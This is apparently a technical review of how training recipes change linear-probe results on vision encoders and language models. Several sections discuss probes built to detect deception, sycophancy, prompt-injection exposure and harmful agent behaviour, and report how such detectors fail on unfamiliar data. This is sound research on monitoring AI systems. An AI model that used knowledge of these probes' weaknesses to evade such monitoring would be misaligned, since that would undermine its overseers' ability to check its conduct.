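| MSN | 76.63 | 73.68 | 76.31 | 76.76 | 75.56 |
| DINO | 76.86 | 70.53 | 75.91 | 76.27 | 75.26 |
| MoCo v3 | 47.84 | 73.20 | 72.91 | 73.10 | 72.10 |
| MAE | 32.30 | 59.09 | 67.27 | 67.40 | 67.35 |

The DINO encoder beats the MoCo v3 encoder by 29 points when both are probed with DINO's recipe, but loses by 2.7 points with MoCo v3's recipe. Mugs and iBOT also beat MoCo v3 by 30 points with DINO's recipe and lose to it with MoCo v3's. The DINO and MoCo v3 groups could each have published a comparison in which their own encoder won by applying their standard recipe, with the same settings, to both encoders.

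The probe result for DeiT, the supervised encoder, varies by less than 0.6 points across the three recipes. This is unsurprising because DeiT was trained with a linear classifier for the same 1,000 classes as its last layer, so the rest of the network learned to produce activations that such a classifier can use.

The recipe can also distort comparisons between versions of a single method. Mugs combines three training objectives, and Lee and colleagues pretrained several versions with some of them removed. The full version scored 75.0, 74.4 and 74.4 per cent under the three recipes, while a version trained only on the "local group" objective scored 31.3, 59.5 and 66.4. The gap between these two versions is therefore 44 points with DINO's recipe but only 8 with MAE's.

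### What the recipe swap can and cannot isolate

The recipes differ in batch size, number of steps, optimiser, learning rate and the layers that the probe reads, so a gap between two columns cannot be attributed to any one of these settings. The number of layers is a particular problem because it changes the representation that the probe reads. A probe that reads four layers instead of one has four times as many inputs, so the best possible linear probe may be better.

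That cannot explain why MoCo v3's accuracy fell from 73.2 to 47.8, however. The model's last layer is among the four that DINO's recipe uses, and a probe can ignore the other three by giving them zero weight, so the extra inputs cannot make the best linear probe worse. When Lee and colleagues added batch normalisation to DINO's recipe and kept the rest, the accuracy rose to 73.1, which shows that the information was already in the features and the original recipe had failed to find a probe that used it.

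Mugs provides the closest thing to a test of the learning rate alone. Its developers' recipe matches DINO's in every listed setting except the learning rate, which is 0.04 instead of 0.001. They reported an accuracy of 78.9 per cent, while Lee and colleagues got 77.9 per cent with DINO's recipe. The same recipe came within 0.2 points of the published scores for DINO and iBOT, whose developers both use 0.001. Reducing the learning rate forty-fold may therefore have lowered Mugs's accuracy by about a point, although software differences could account for some of the drop.

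Comparing each recipe with its normalised version isolates the effect of normalisation much better, because nothing else changes. With normalisation, the gap between results under DINO's and MoCo v3's recipes falls from 25.4 to 1.0 points for the MoCo v3 encoder, from 26.8 to less than 0.1 for MAE and from 6.3 to 1.0 for DINO. The largest remaining gap is 1.5 points, for Mugs. Under all three normalised recipes, DINO's encoder beats MoCo v3's by 3.0 to 3.2 points, and the seven encoders rank in the same order.

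They rank in the same order under k-nearest-neighbour classification, which labels an image from the most similar training images without any fitting. This agreement is reassuring, but the two methods measure different things. MAE, for example, scores 27 per cent with nearest neighbours and 67 per cent with a normalised probe.

Lee and colleagues attribute the benefit of normalisation to differences in the variance of the activations, and their plots show that the distributions differ considerably between encoders. But the plots do not fully explain the results. MoCo v3 and MAE have the most widely spread activations, which alone would help a probe learn faster at a small learning rate, yet they did worst at that rate. A plausible reason is that a few directions account for most of the spread while the class information lies in others, but a histogram of all the activations cannot show whether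 this is so.

Normalisation slightly lowers probe scores for encoders that already have a well-tuned recipe. DINO loses 0.6 points and MoCo v3 loses 1.1, each under its own recipe. Rescaling the inputs does not change how well the best linear probe can do, so the loss must come from the fitting. This may be because the researchers did not retune the learning rates after adding normalisation.

A remaining difference of one point between recipes is still too large for comparing models with similar scores. Mugs, iBOT and MSN are within half a point of each other under MoCo v3's normalised recipe, and each scores more than a point higher under DINO's. Their order stays the same when they are all probed with the same recipe, but someone comparing scores from three papers that used different recipes could easily get it wrong.

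### When normalisation makes no difference

*A Closer Look at Benchmarking Self-Supervised Pre-training with Image Classification* (Marks, Knott and colleagues, 2024) compared 26 encoders with and without normalised activations. Normalisation had no significant effect on some encoders and a large positive effect on others, especially those that, like MAE, learn by filling in hidden parts of images. With normalisation, linear probes and nearest neighbours ranked the encoders almost identically on ImageNet, with a rank correlation of 0.99. These results broadly confirm, on a much larger set of models, what Lee and colleagues found.

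The effect can also differ between two versions of the same encoder. Tian, Fan and colleagues (2023), in *StableRep*, pretrained an encoder on artificial images from a text-to-image generator and probed it after 35 and after 105 epochs of pretraining:

| Length of pretraining | Probe with batch normalisation | Probe without |
|---|---|---|
| 35 epochs | 73.5 | 71.4 |
| 105 epochs | 75.2 | 75.4 |

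Normalisation raises the shorter run's score by 2.1 points and lowers the longer run's by 0.2. Tripling the pretraining therefore appears to add 1.7 points when the probe includes normalisation and 4.0 when it doesn't.

The normalisation layer also affects how StableRep compares with CLIP, which learns by matching images with their captions. Tian and colleagues report that StableRep leads a CLIP model trained on real photographs by 3.2 points, 73.5 against 70.3. They describe adding the layer for StableRep. If the probe on CLIP had no such layer, StableRep's lead would be 1.1 points with neither probe using one. The lead could be different with the layer on both probes, since normalisation might also have helped CLIP.

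They suggest that normalisation helps when the encoder has not finished its own training. The evidence is weak, because it comes from two versions of one encoder. Lee and colleagues pretrained a DINO encoder for only 100 epochs and found a gap of 1.5 points between the unnormalised DINO and MoCo v3 recipes, compared with 6.3 points for the encoder that DINO's developers released, so short pretraining evidently does not always make an encoder more sensitive to the recipe. Until someone varies the length of pretraining across several methods, it is safest to assume that one cannot tell in advance which encoders need normalisation.

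### The best of many attempts

Researchers have usually responded to this sensitivity by trying several recipes and reporting the best result. The learning rates vary widely. *Towards Efficient and Effective Self-Supervised Learning of Visual Representations* (2022) uses 1.0 for its probes on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two collections of small images, and 30 for its probes on SimSiam, a self-supervised method. *VICRegL* (2022) searches over several rates for every model, including 1, 10 and 30. *EquiMod* uses 0.2. All three train with SGD and batches of 256 or 512 images.

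Sweeping the learning rate makes sense because the researcher wants to know how well the best linear probe can do, and trying several rates for each encoder gets closer to that than using one rate for all of them. The results of Lee and colleagues support this. If one keeps each encoder's better score from the two unnormalised recipes, MoCo v3 gets 73.2 instead of 47.8, and the encoders rank in the same order as with normalisation, except that DINO and MSN, 0.2 points apart, swap places.

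But the same sweep leaves MAE at 59.1 per cent, while a normalised probe reaches 67.4. A sweep helps only if it includes a recipe that works, and even a wide range of learning rates may not be enough, because a single rate cannot make up for large differences in variance between feature directions. Tian and colleagues tried nine rates spanning a factor of 500, and their unnormalised probe on the shorter StableRep run still scored 2.1 points lower than the normalised one.

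The range of learning rates in a sweep can favour one encoder over another. *Towards Efficient and Effective Self-Supervised Learning of Visual Representations* chose a rate of 1.0 from five candidates between 0.1 and 2.0, but used 30 for SimSiam, as that method's developers recommend. Trying the same five candidates on every encoder would have looked fair, even though SimSiam's recommended rate is fifteen times the largest of them.

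Researchers also choose recipes for convenience. *A Large-scale Study of Representation Learning with the Visual Task Adaptation Benchmark* (2019) trained its linear probes with the same settings as its smaller sweep for fine-tuning, which updates the whole network. This keeps the two evaluations comparable, but settings that suit a whole network may leave a probe undertrained. SimCLR's probe, by contrast, used a larger learning rate and more epochs than its fine-tuning did.

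Separate tuning makes a difference between two methods harder to interpret. In *Augmentations vs Algorithms*, Morningstar, Bijamov and colleagues (2024) tried to reproduce six self-supervised methods within one framework. No single probing recipe worked well for all six, so they had to use different learning rates, weight decays, optimisers and numbers of epochs for different methods to match the published scores. They kept each method's own recipe because its developers had already tuned it.

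Morningstar and colleagues then attributed about 5 points of the progress between early and recent methods to more varied image alterations during pretraining, 1.8 to a slowly updated copy of the encoder and 0.3 to an extra prediction network. They measured these effects mainly by changing one component of a method, which largely avoids comparing scores from different recipes. However, a recipe that suits the original encoder may not suit the altered one, as the experiment with Mugs showed. The 5-point effect would probably remain under a different recipe, but 0.3 points is smaller than most of the gaps that remained between normalised recipes in the study by Lee and colleagues.

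Marks and colleagues instead used one recipe for every encoder, which they derived from the literature as typical. They argued that separate sweeps confound published scores, and accepted that their own results might differ from those scores. A common recipe is safe only if it includes normalisation, as theirs did. Without normalisation, it can produce the 29-point lead that DINO's encoder had over MoCo v3's.

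### Choosing a recipe on the test images

Researchers report ImageNet scores on the validation set because the official test labels are private. If they also use that set to choose the probe's learning rate, the reported score is slightly too high, because the winning probe may have done best partly by chance. Kolesnikov and colleagues avoided this in most of their experiments by setting aside 50,000 training images. *Compressive Visual Representations* (2021) chooses among five learning rates "on a validation set". For eleven smaller datasets, Tian and colleagues used L-BFGS instead of SGD and selected one of 45 L2 penalties on validation data.

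Choosing the best probe by its score on the test images is a minor fault on ImageNet, but it can be a serious one on a small dataset. Suppose sixteen probes each have a true accuracy of 75 per cent and make independent errors. On average, the best of the sixteen will score about 0.3 points too high on 50,000 images and about 4.4 points too high on 300. Probes on the same encoder make many of the same errors, so the real bias is smaller in both cases.

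Knobel, Zisserman and Asano (2026) ran a large learning-rate sweep in *Self-Supervised Learning of Structured Dynamics from Videos*. They built a model that describes the motion in a video with two vectors, one for the main source of movement and one for the rest. To find out what these vectors encode, they trained linear probes to predict properties such as camera movement. They trained each probe at 16 learning rates in parallel, from 0.00001 to 0.5, for 100 epochs, and evaluated it after every epoch. The rates come from the paper and code for DINOv2, a successor to DINO, so more than one group has used this practice, though a single study cannot show how common it is. The sweep takes little compute because the researchers compute the vectors once and reuse them for every probe.

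Knobel and colleagues report the best held-out result over all learning rates and epochs, the best of up to 1,600 evaluations. They apply the same procedure to every model and explain that it makes the comparison less sensitive to the probe's settings. It does protect a model from losing because of an unsuitable learning rate. But they use the same held-out data to choose the probe and to score it, and some of their datasets are small, including one that draws its test clips from only 30 videos.

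The bias can differ between models even when the procedure is the same, because a model whose probes fluctuate more from epoch to epoch has more chances of a lucky high score. Readers also can't tell from the published numbers how much the choice of learning rate mattered. Knobel and colleagues repeat their experiments with three random seeds and report the standard deviation, but each of the three results is already the best of its sweep. A model that works at almost any learning rate could therefore have the same average and standard deviation as one that works at only a single rate.

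## How far do probe results on language models move?

When researchers vary the learning rate within a sensible range, the accuracy of language-model probes changes by about half a percentage point, or their AUROC by about 0.005. Wider sweeps have changed AUROC by about 0.05. Outright failures are rarer but have much larger effects, and at least one published probe appears to have learned nothing from its layer. Which tokens the probe reads and how closely the test texts resemble the training texts can matter more than any of the swept settings, with differences of 0.15 to 0.3. Researchers have run far fewer direct tests on language models than on vision models, and none of the studies below compares learning-rate schedules.

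### Fewer examples than dimensions

Researchers who study language models often have fewer examples than dimensions, whereas vision researchers usually have over a million labelled images for activation vectors of a few hundred to a few thousand numbers. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, trained probes on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for deception, awareness that a situation is high-stakes, and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false claim). For deception, they put each of 306 true facts after an instruction to be honest and again after an instruction to be deceptive. They trained on four fifths of these 612 texts, so the probe had about 490 examples for 4,096 weights. The other two behaviours had roughly 2,700 and 3,000 training examples.

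Training sets this small are usually separable, so many classifiers are perfect on the training data, and the penalty or the stopping rule determines which one training produces. Bajwa and Poesio use an L2 penalty with λ = 10 throughout, but the same λ can mean different amounts of regularisation. Scikit-learn, a widely used Python library, adds the penalty to the sum of the losses, not their average. Under this convention, if each text contributes one vector, λ = 10 is about six times as strong relative to the data on 490 examples as on 3,000.

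Larger datasets reduce the problem but may be less varied than their size suggests. In *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*, the probe training set for Qwen3-8B has 32,148 examples, all from eight combinations of attack, agent instruction and task environment. The researchers test the probe on "held-out strict" data, in which all three are new. With small training sets, training AUROC rises quickly and held-out AUROC lags behind, which suggests that the probe first learns features specific to the training combinations. A probe trained on 256 examples reaches a held-out AUROC of 0.909, while training on all 32,148 gives 0.976 at the best layer.

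### A few enormous activations

In *LLM.int8()*, a 2022 paper on running language models at lower numerical precision, Dettmers, Lewis and colleagues found that some dimensions of a model's activations, called outlier dimensions, have values up to 20 times larger than the others. In a model with 6.7 billion parameters, these values were concentrated in only six dimensions. If an outlier dimension's standard deviation is also 20 times larger, its variance is 400 times larger, and gradient descent needs about 400 times as many steps to fit an ordinary dimension as well as it fits the outlier.

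Sun, Chen and colleagues documented more extreme cases in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024). The largest activation they list for LLaMA2-7B is about 2,600, while the median is about 0.2. These massive activations occur in a few fixed dimensions and only at certain tokens, mainly the first token of the text and, in some models, the first full stop or line break. Their values hardly depend on what the text is about.

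A probe that reads only the last token will usually miss these very large activations, but a probe that averages over all tokens will include them, and a nearly constant activation then produces an average that depends on text length. Suppose the first token has a value of 2,600 in one dimension and the other tokens have values near zero. The average is 52 for a text of 50 tokens and 26 for a text of 100. If lengths are spread evenly between these two, the variance of the average is about 53. Gradient descent on the squared loss then diverges if the learning rate exceeds 2/53, or 0.038. If the useful information lies in a direction with a variance of 0.0025, gradient descent needs about 7,300 steps to fit half of the useful signal and 49,000 to fit 99 per cent, even at that limit.

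Standardisation removes this imbalance because these outliers lie along single dimensions. It works less well when only a few examples contain the extreme value. If one last-token vector in 500 has a value of 2,600 in some dimension and the others vary by about 0.3, the standard deviation in that dimension is 116. Standardisation then shrinks the ordinary variation to 0.003 and leaves the outlier 22 standard deviations from the mean.

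Another option is to leave out the tokens that carry massive activations. Bajwa and Poesio excluded the markers that a chat template puts around each message, which made up 53 per cent of the tokens in their high-stakes training texts. They excluded them because the markers are identical in both classes and diluted the signal, but this should also remove the opening token and its massive activations.

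### Sweeping the learning rate and batch size

The most detailed of these sweeps comes from the work on prompt-injection exposure. The researchers trained probes on layers 12, 18 and 24 of Qwen3-8B with every combination of four learning rates and four batch sizes, always for ten epochs and on standardised activations. Averaged over the three layers, held-out AUROC was:

| Learning rate | Batch of 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 |
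|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.969 | 0.969 | 0.970 | 0.967 |
| 0.0003 | 0.965 | 0.967 | 0.967 | 0.970 |
| 0.001 | 0.949 | 0.961 | 0.965 | 0.966 |
| 0.003 | 0.919 | 0.947 | 0.960 | 0.964 |

The 48 individual runs range from 0.912 to 0.974, so the claim that a linear probe can detect exposure to an injected instruction holds in all of them. Comparisons between models are less reliable, because the researchers' best-layer results for eight models, from 2 billion to 2.8 trillion parameters, range from 0.934 to 0.979, a slightly narrower spread than the table shows for a single model.

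The scores in the table vary mostly with the learning rate divided by the batch size. For example, a rate of 0.0003 with batches of 64, 0.001 with 256 and 0.003 with 512 have similar ratios, and they score 0.965, 0.965 and 0.964. A higher ratio makes each step noisier and increases the sum of the learning rates over training, so even the full sweep cannot separate noise from overfitting. Running the worst setting for one epoch instead of ten would help separate them, because it would cut the sum tenfold without changing the noise in each step.

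The researchers also varied the number of epochs separately, which is the closest thing here to a direct test of training length. They trained probes at every available layer for 1, 3, 5 and 10 epochs. On Kimi-K3, the largest of the eight models, the best layer's AUROC fell from 0.974 after one epoch to 0.953 after ten. Since only the length changed, this is good evidence that longer training can hurt on new kinds of attack. The best number of epochs differed between models, so no single length suited them all. (The published figures for Kimi-K3 also disagree with each other: the main text gives 0.977 and an appendix 0.960, apparently for the same five-epoch probe.)

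The best layer stayed the same across these training lengths for several models, including Kimi-K3, but shifted for others. In many models, a broad group of neighbouring layers scores almost equally well, so a small change in the fit can change which layer is best without changing the overall pattern of scores. Naming a range of layers is therefore safer than naming a single best one. The choice of layer can matter a great deal on unfamiliar data. For Qwen3.5-9B, the average AUROC on the training data is 0.982, while held-out AUROC averages 0.718 over all layers but reaches 0.926 at layer 2.

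### Nine refits on hospital records

*A General Multimodal Probing Framework for Data Fusion and Prediction* includes a narrower sweep. The researchers refitted a probe that assigns hospital admissions to seven diagnosis groups, using the final layer of MedFound-Llama3-8B, a medical language model. They tried three learning rates with three random seeds each:

| Learning rate | Mean accuracy (%) | Standard deviation across seeds |
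|---|---|---|
| 0.00005 | 87.7 | 0.4 |
| 0.0001 | 88.2 | 0.3 |
| 0.0002 | 87.8 | 0.2 |

The means differ by 0.5 points, about the difference expected from variation between seeds and a test set of only 2,047 admissions. The learning rate had no clear effect on the level of the scores within this fourfold range. Its effect on the ranking of layers remains untested.

Even a half-point shift can matter when the differences being studied are small. Of the six language models compared, the four with 8 billion parameters scored between 87.7 and 88.5 per cent. MedFound scored lowest of these four at 87.7, but it averaged 88.2 over three seeds at the same learning rate, so the order of the four models is unreliable.

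Running the language model on different hardware had an effect of similar size. The researchers extracted activations from MedGemma-27B twice, on different GPUs and with different extraction code, and the resulting accuracies differed by 0.4 to 0.7 points. They attribute this to low-precision arithmetic. The difference changed one of the conclusions. Under a measure that also accepts certain related diagnoses, adding laboratory results and prescriptions to the doctors' notes improved the probe by a statistically significant 1.5 points in one extraction. In the other, the improvement was 0.5 points and not significant.

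Cutting the input text limit from 3,000 to 2,000 characters had a larger effect than either, lowering accuracy from 87.7 to 84.4 per cent.

### Little evidence on the penalty

Theory suggests that penalty strength should matter most when the data are separable, but published sweeps provide little evidence on this. Ostmeier, Axelrod and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient-Stable Attention Heads Signal LLM Correctness*, use logistic regression to predict whether a model's answer is correct. Their ℓ1 penalty adds up the absolute values of the weights and pushes many of them to exactly zero. They report stable performance at a regularisation setting of 0.1 and with only 20 per cent of the training data. But their main probe reads one number per attention head, a measure of how widely that head spreads its attention, and they sample up to 30,000 training examples per dataset, which makes the fitting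 problem much easier than one with 4,096 activations and 490 examples.

*Agent Safety From Within* uses validation data to choose the L2 penalty, the layer and the way of combining tokens. This is a sensible way to get a good probe. But because it chooses all three together, readers can't tell from the final score how much less accurate the probe would have been with a different penalty.

A comparison by Bajwa and Poesio provides some indirect evidence. For every behaviour they fitted a logistic probe and a "mass-mean" probe, whose weight vector is simply the average activation of one class minus the average of the other. The two are related. At w = 0, with equal numbers in each class, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss is

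(μ₀ − μ₁)/4

where μ₁ and μ₀ are the average activations of the positive and negative classes. The first step of gradient descent therefore points along the mass-mean direction. So does the solution under an extremely strong L2 penalty, which keeps w close to zero. Mass-mean thus resembles a logistic probe with as much regularisation as possible, although Bajwa and Poesio standardise the activations only for the logistic probe, so the correspondence is not exact.

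On the last token of the deception texts, the logistic probe did better than the mass-mean probe on held-out examples of the same kind, with an AUROC of 0.996 against 0.948. It did much worse on two datasets of a different kind, with 0.571 against 0.696. Both probes used the same vectors, so these gaps come only from the fitting method. When activations were averaged over tokens, the logistic probe did better on the new datasets, with 0.722 against 0.679. On these data, neither amount of regularisation is better in general.

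### Six recipes from 2026

These five studies use six different recipes:

| What the probe predicts | Optimiser | Penalty or weight decay | Training length | Input scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt-injection exposure | AdamW, rate 0.0001, batch 64 | none listed | 5 epochs | standardised |
| Hospital diagnosis | Adam, rate 0.0001, batch 16 | decay 0.00001 | at most 50 epochs, with early stopping | none listed |
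| Deception, stakes, sycophancy: last token or average | L-BFGS | L2, λ = 10 | at most 1,000 iterations | standardised |
| Deception, stakes, sycophancy: learned token weights | AdamW, rate 0.005, full batch | decay 0.001 | 200 steps | none listed |
| Harmful agent behaviour | logistic regression | L2, chosen on validation data | set by the solver | standardised |
| Correctness of an answer | logistic regression | ℓ1 | set by the solver | none listed |

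The three recipes that use Adam or AdamW differ widely in how far they let a weight move. On Qwen3-8B, the prompt-injection probe takes about 2,500 steps of at most about 0.0001 each, so no weight can move much further than 0.25. The limit is about 1 for the recipe with 200 full-batch steps, and about 3 for the hospital probe if it runs for all 50 epochs. Whether 0.25 is enough depends on the scale of the inputs, which is one reason standardisation matters so much for short runs.

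Copying another group's settings does not guarantee the same results. Bajwa and Poesio took their L2 penalty from an earlier study of deception in a 70-billion-parameter model. The earlier probe scored 0.964 on a set of role-playing dialogues, while theirs scored 0.706. They think model size is the most plausible explanation, and they point to similar gaps for high-stakes situations. But they also cite a direct comparison in which the same high-stakes probe scored 0.887 on an 8-billion-parameter model and 0.916 on a 70-billion-parameter one. That difference is about 0.03, while their own gap on real conversations is about 0.2. Size probably explains only part of their gap, and differences in the data, the choice of tokens and the training recipe may explain the rest.

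### When a probe learns nothing

Marks, Rager and colleagues reported in *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024) that they could not train a probe on a language model's final layer to predict a person's profession from a short biography with above-chance accuracy. They used an earlier layer instead. The final layer may no longer contain the profession in linear form, or training may have failed to find a probe that works.

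The gradient formula above makes the first explanation hard to believe. Unless the average activations for the two professions are equal in every dimension, the gradient at w = 0 is not zero, and some linear probe achieves a lower loss than guessing. Exact equality is very unlikely because the model uses the final layer to predict the next word, and biographies of nurses and professors continue with different words.

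The fit, however, could easily have failed. If the activations average 10 in absolute value across 4,096 dimensions, a single Adam step at a learning rate of 0.01 can change the probe's output by about 400, and the probe may jump back and forth without settling. Refitting with standardised inputs and a solver such as L-BFGS would test this directly.

Probes on the final layers of other models work well. In *Agent Safety From Within*, a standardised probe on Qwen3-4B has a macro-F1 of 79.0 at the final layer and 80.9 at its best layer, the 22nd of 36. (F1 combines the share of flagged cases that are right with the share of real cases that the probe flags, and macro-F1 averages F1 over the classes.) Ostmeier and colleagues report an average AUROC of 0.868 for logistic probes trained and tested on final-layer activations from the same dataset. These results come from different models and tasks,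 but they make it less plausible that final layers generally lack linearly readable information.

The hospital study contains a clearer case of a probe that learned nothing. On MIMIC-III, an older set of records, the researchers probed layer 1 of MedFound using structured data such as laboratory results, doctors' notes, and both together. All three probes scored 57.28 per cent on the lenient accuracy measure. They evidently gave every patient the most common diagnosis, coronary artery disease, which was correct for 788 of the 1,971 test admissions. The measure also counts that answer as close enough for the 85 heart failure admissions and the 256 valve disease admissions, which brings the total to 1,129, or 57.28 per cent.

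Missing information is again an unlikely explanation, because averaging an early layer's activations over all tokens preserves much of the information about which words occur. On the main dataset, a simple classifier based on word frequencies scored 88.7 per cent, against 88.9 for the best MedGemma probe. With the same training recipe on MIMIC-III, a probe on layer 2 of MedGemma reached 85.5 per cent on the lenient measure.

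The stopping rule may have caused the failure by ending training before the probe changed any of its predictions. Training ends when validation accuracy has not improved for ten epochs, and accuracy stays constant for as long as the probe gives every patient the same diagnosis, even if its loss is falling. Activations in early layers are often small, which slows the fit, and the listed settings do not include standardisation.

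This affects the researchers' conclusion that models differ in where diagnostic information "consolidates", which they infer from a steep rise in accuracy between MedFound's early and middle layers. On MIMIC-III, accuracy with both kinds of input rises from 57.3 per cent at layer 1 to 77.9 at layer 8 and 87.1 at layer 32. Some of the later improvement may be real, but the layer 1 score measures only how common coronary artery disease is. Readers can detect the failure from the three identical numbers, but could have mistaken a single score of 57 per cent for a weak signal.

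### Pooling and token position

A researcher has to choose one token's activation vector or combine those of several tokens, which is called pooling. Bajwa and Poesio compared three kinds of logistic probe. One reads only the last token, one averages over the tokens, and one learns how much weight to give each token. On test data that differed from the training data, their AUROCs were:

| Behaviour | Last token | Average | Learned weights |
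|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | 0.571 | 0.722 | 0.685 |
| High-stakes situations | 0.686 | 0.774 | 0.755 |
| Sycophancy | 0.847 | 0.825 | 0.861 |

For deception, results from reading the last token and from averaging over tokens differ by 0.15, about three times the range of the large learning-rate sweep. The best choice depends on where the texts differ. In the sycophancy data, the honest and sycophantic replies usually differ only in the final answer, so averaging dilutes the difference. Evidence that a situation is dangerous can appear anywhere in a conversation, so a probe that reads only the last token does worse.

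The result for the probe with learned weights is harder to interpret because that probe also uses a different optimiser, learning rate and penalty. Its deficit of 0.037 on deception could come from the pooling or from these other training settings. The last-token and average probes use the same training settings as each other, so the difference between their results is better evidence about pooling.

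Token position has effects of similar size in the prompt-injection study. The best layer reaches 0.976 near the point where Qwen3-8B is about to begin its reply, 0.935 after the model has written its reasoning, and 0.794 after it has written a tool call.

Unlike the learning rate, the choice of token changes the representation being probed, so even perfectly trained probes could score differently. The average over tokens may contain information that the last token lacks, and vice versa. The training recipe can still matter when pooling has a large effect, but two studies with identical recipes may be measuring different things if they pool tokens differently.

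### New kinds of test data

Some of the largest drops occur when the test data differ from the training data. Bajwa and Poesio's deception probe, with activations averaged over tokens, has an AUROC of 1.000 on new examples of the kind it was trained on. It scores 0.974 on a small dataset where, as in training, only the instructions distinguish honest from deceptive texts. It scores 0.706 on role-playing dialogues, where the answers differ.

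In *Agent Safety From Within*, the probe on Qwen3-4B averages a macro-F1 of 80.7 over six collections of agent behaviour when it trains on part of each. When the researchers leave one collection out of training and test on it, the average falls to 62.6. A shortage of examples cannot explain the drop, because the probes that leave a collection out train on about 7,900 examples, while the probe that trains on all six uses 5,700.

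Ostmeier and colleagues report that the AUROC of probes on hidden states falls by 0.299 when the test questions come from another dataset. This is inconsistent with the AUROC of 0.739 they also report for such transferred probes, which would imply a drop of only about 0.13.

The training recipe can affect the size of these drops. In the last-token deception experiment, the logistic probe scores 0.05 higher than the other fitting method on familiar data but 0.125 lower on the new datasets, so choosing by the familiar-data score would select the probe that does worse on new data. In the Kimi-K3 result, nine more epochs of training also lowered the score on unfamiliar attacks. The hospital sweep found almost no effect, but its test patients came from the same source as its training patients. It also covered a much narrower range of learning rates than the prompt-injection sweep, so these two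 sweeps alone don't show that recipes matter more on unfamiliar data. Running the same sweep on familiar and unfamiliar test sets would settle the question with little extra work, because the activations and trained probes would be the same for both.

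## Does the direction a probe finds depend on how it was trained?

The direction a probe finds does depend on how the probe was trained. Two probes can label every sentence correctly with weight vectors 76 degrees apart, and changing the fitting method is enough to produce a gap that large. The difference hardly matters to someone who only wants the labels, but it does matter to researchers who add the weight vector to a model's activations to steer it, or who project the vector out to erase a concept. It also matters to those who use the effect of such an erasure as evidence that the model relies on the information the probe detects.

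### Several perfect probes for the same data

Suppose a layer has two dimensions. A true sentence shifts the activation by (1, 0) and a false one by (−1, 0). The topic also shifts it, by (0.8, 0.2) if the sentence is about Europe and by (−0.8, −0.2) if it isn't. Topic and truth are independent, so four activation vectors are equally common:

| | About Europe | Not about Europe |
|---|---|---|
| True | (1.8, 0.2) | (0.2, −0.2) |
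| False | (−0.2, 0.2) | (−1.8, −0.2) |

A probe with w = (1, 0) gets all four right, although its output for a true sentence varies between 0.2 and 1.8 with the topic. A probe with w = (1, −4) cancels the effect of the topic, because 0.8 − 4 × 0.2 = 0, and outputs exactly 1 or −1. The cosine between the two weight vectors is 1/√17, or about 0.24.

Standard methods produce both of these probes and others in between. Let δ = μ₁ − μ₀ be the difference between the average true and the average false activation, Σ the covariance within the classes, and L the average cross-entropy loss:

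| Method | Weight vector | Iterative optimiser? | Direction here | Cosine with δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | δ | no | (1, 0) | 1 |
| Linear discriminant analysis | Σ⁻¹δ | no | (1, −4) | 0.24 |
| Logistic regression, α = 0.1 | minimises L + α‖w‖² | yes | (1, −0.15) | 0.99 |
| Logistic regression, α = 0.01 | same | yes | (1, −0.62) | 0.85 |
| Logistic regression, α = 0.001 | same | yes | (1, −0.98) | 0.71 |
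| Maximum margin | shortest w with yᵢ(w·hᵢ) ≥ 1 for every i | yes | (1, −1) | 0.71 |

All six probes are 100 per cent accurate. Changing only the penalty rotates the logistic regression direction by about 36 degrees between the third and fifth rows. The direction stays near the difference of means when the penalty is strong and approaches the maximum-margin direction as the penalty weakens. Gradient descent without a penalty also approaches the maximum-margin direction, but very slowly.

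Computing the difference of means takes only two averages and a subtraction, while linear discriminant analysis (LDA) also requires solving a system of linear equations. Marks and Tegmark describe LDA as taking the difference of means after whitening, which rescales the activations so that they are uncorrelated and have unit variance within each class. The penalised logistic probe and the maximum-margin probe normally need an iterative solver.

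LDA doesn't use an optimiser, but it may still require a choice. In this example Σ has no inverse because the two vectors in each class lie on a line. The same happens whenever there are fewer examples than dimensions. The usual fix is to add a small number ε to the diagonal of Σ, which makes the direction (0.04 + ε, −0.16). Up to scale, this is about (1, −4) for a tiny ε, (1, −3.2) for ε = 0.01, and close to the difference of means for a large ε.

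Marks and Tegmark prove that LDA and logistic regression find the same direction if both classes are Gaussian with equal covariance and the data are unlimited. *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity* (2026) relies on this result to substitute one direction for the other. Its probes all have an AUROC above 0.95 on familiar data, and it predicts that the two directions will differ more on harder tasks. But they can differ even when AUROC is high, because a weakly penalised logistic probe trained on a small, separable dataset moves towards the maximum-margin direction instead.

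### A good direction for reading may be a poor one for steering

In the example, adding δ = (2, 0) turns a false sentence into a true one without changing its topic. Adding a multiple of (1, −4) also changes the topic. The multiple just large enough for the probe to give the average false sentence the same score as the average true one is (0.12, −0.47). This shift equals the full change from false to true plus a change of topic somewhat larger than the one from European to non-European.

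The same problem arises in real models, because a classifier's weights also cancel unrelated variation. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, compared the weight vector of each of 150 probes with that probe's activation pattern, the direction in which the activations change as the probe's output changes. The median cosine between the two was 0.30 on one model and 0.23 on the other.

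Marks and Tegmark tested how well different directions steer LLaMA-2 models with 13 and 70 billion parameters. They gave the model a statement such as "The Spanish word 'fruta' means 'goat'" and asked whether it was true. Then they shifted the activations at the end of the statement along a probe's direction, with the scaling rule used above. A score of 0 means that the shift had no effect. A score of 1 means that the model called false statements true as confidently as it did genuinely true ones, or the reverse:

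| Probe's training statements | Method | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | logistic | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.55 | 0.99 |
| Cities | difference of means | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
| Cities and their negations | logistic | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Cities and their negations | difference of means | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
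| "x is larger than y" | logistic | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.96 |
| "x is larger than y" | difference of means | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.67 | 1.01 |

The probes classified the Spanish statements about equally well, so you could not predict these differences from their accuracy. The difference of means has a large advantage on the 13B model and a smaller one on the 70B model, where the logistic direction is sometimes better for turning true statements into false ones.

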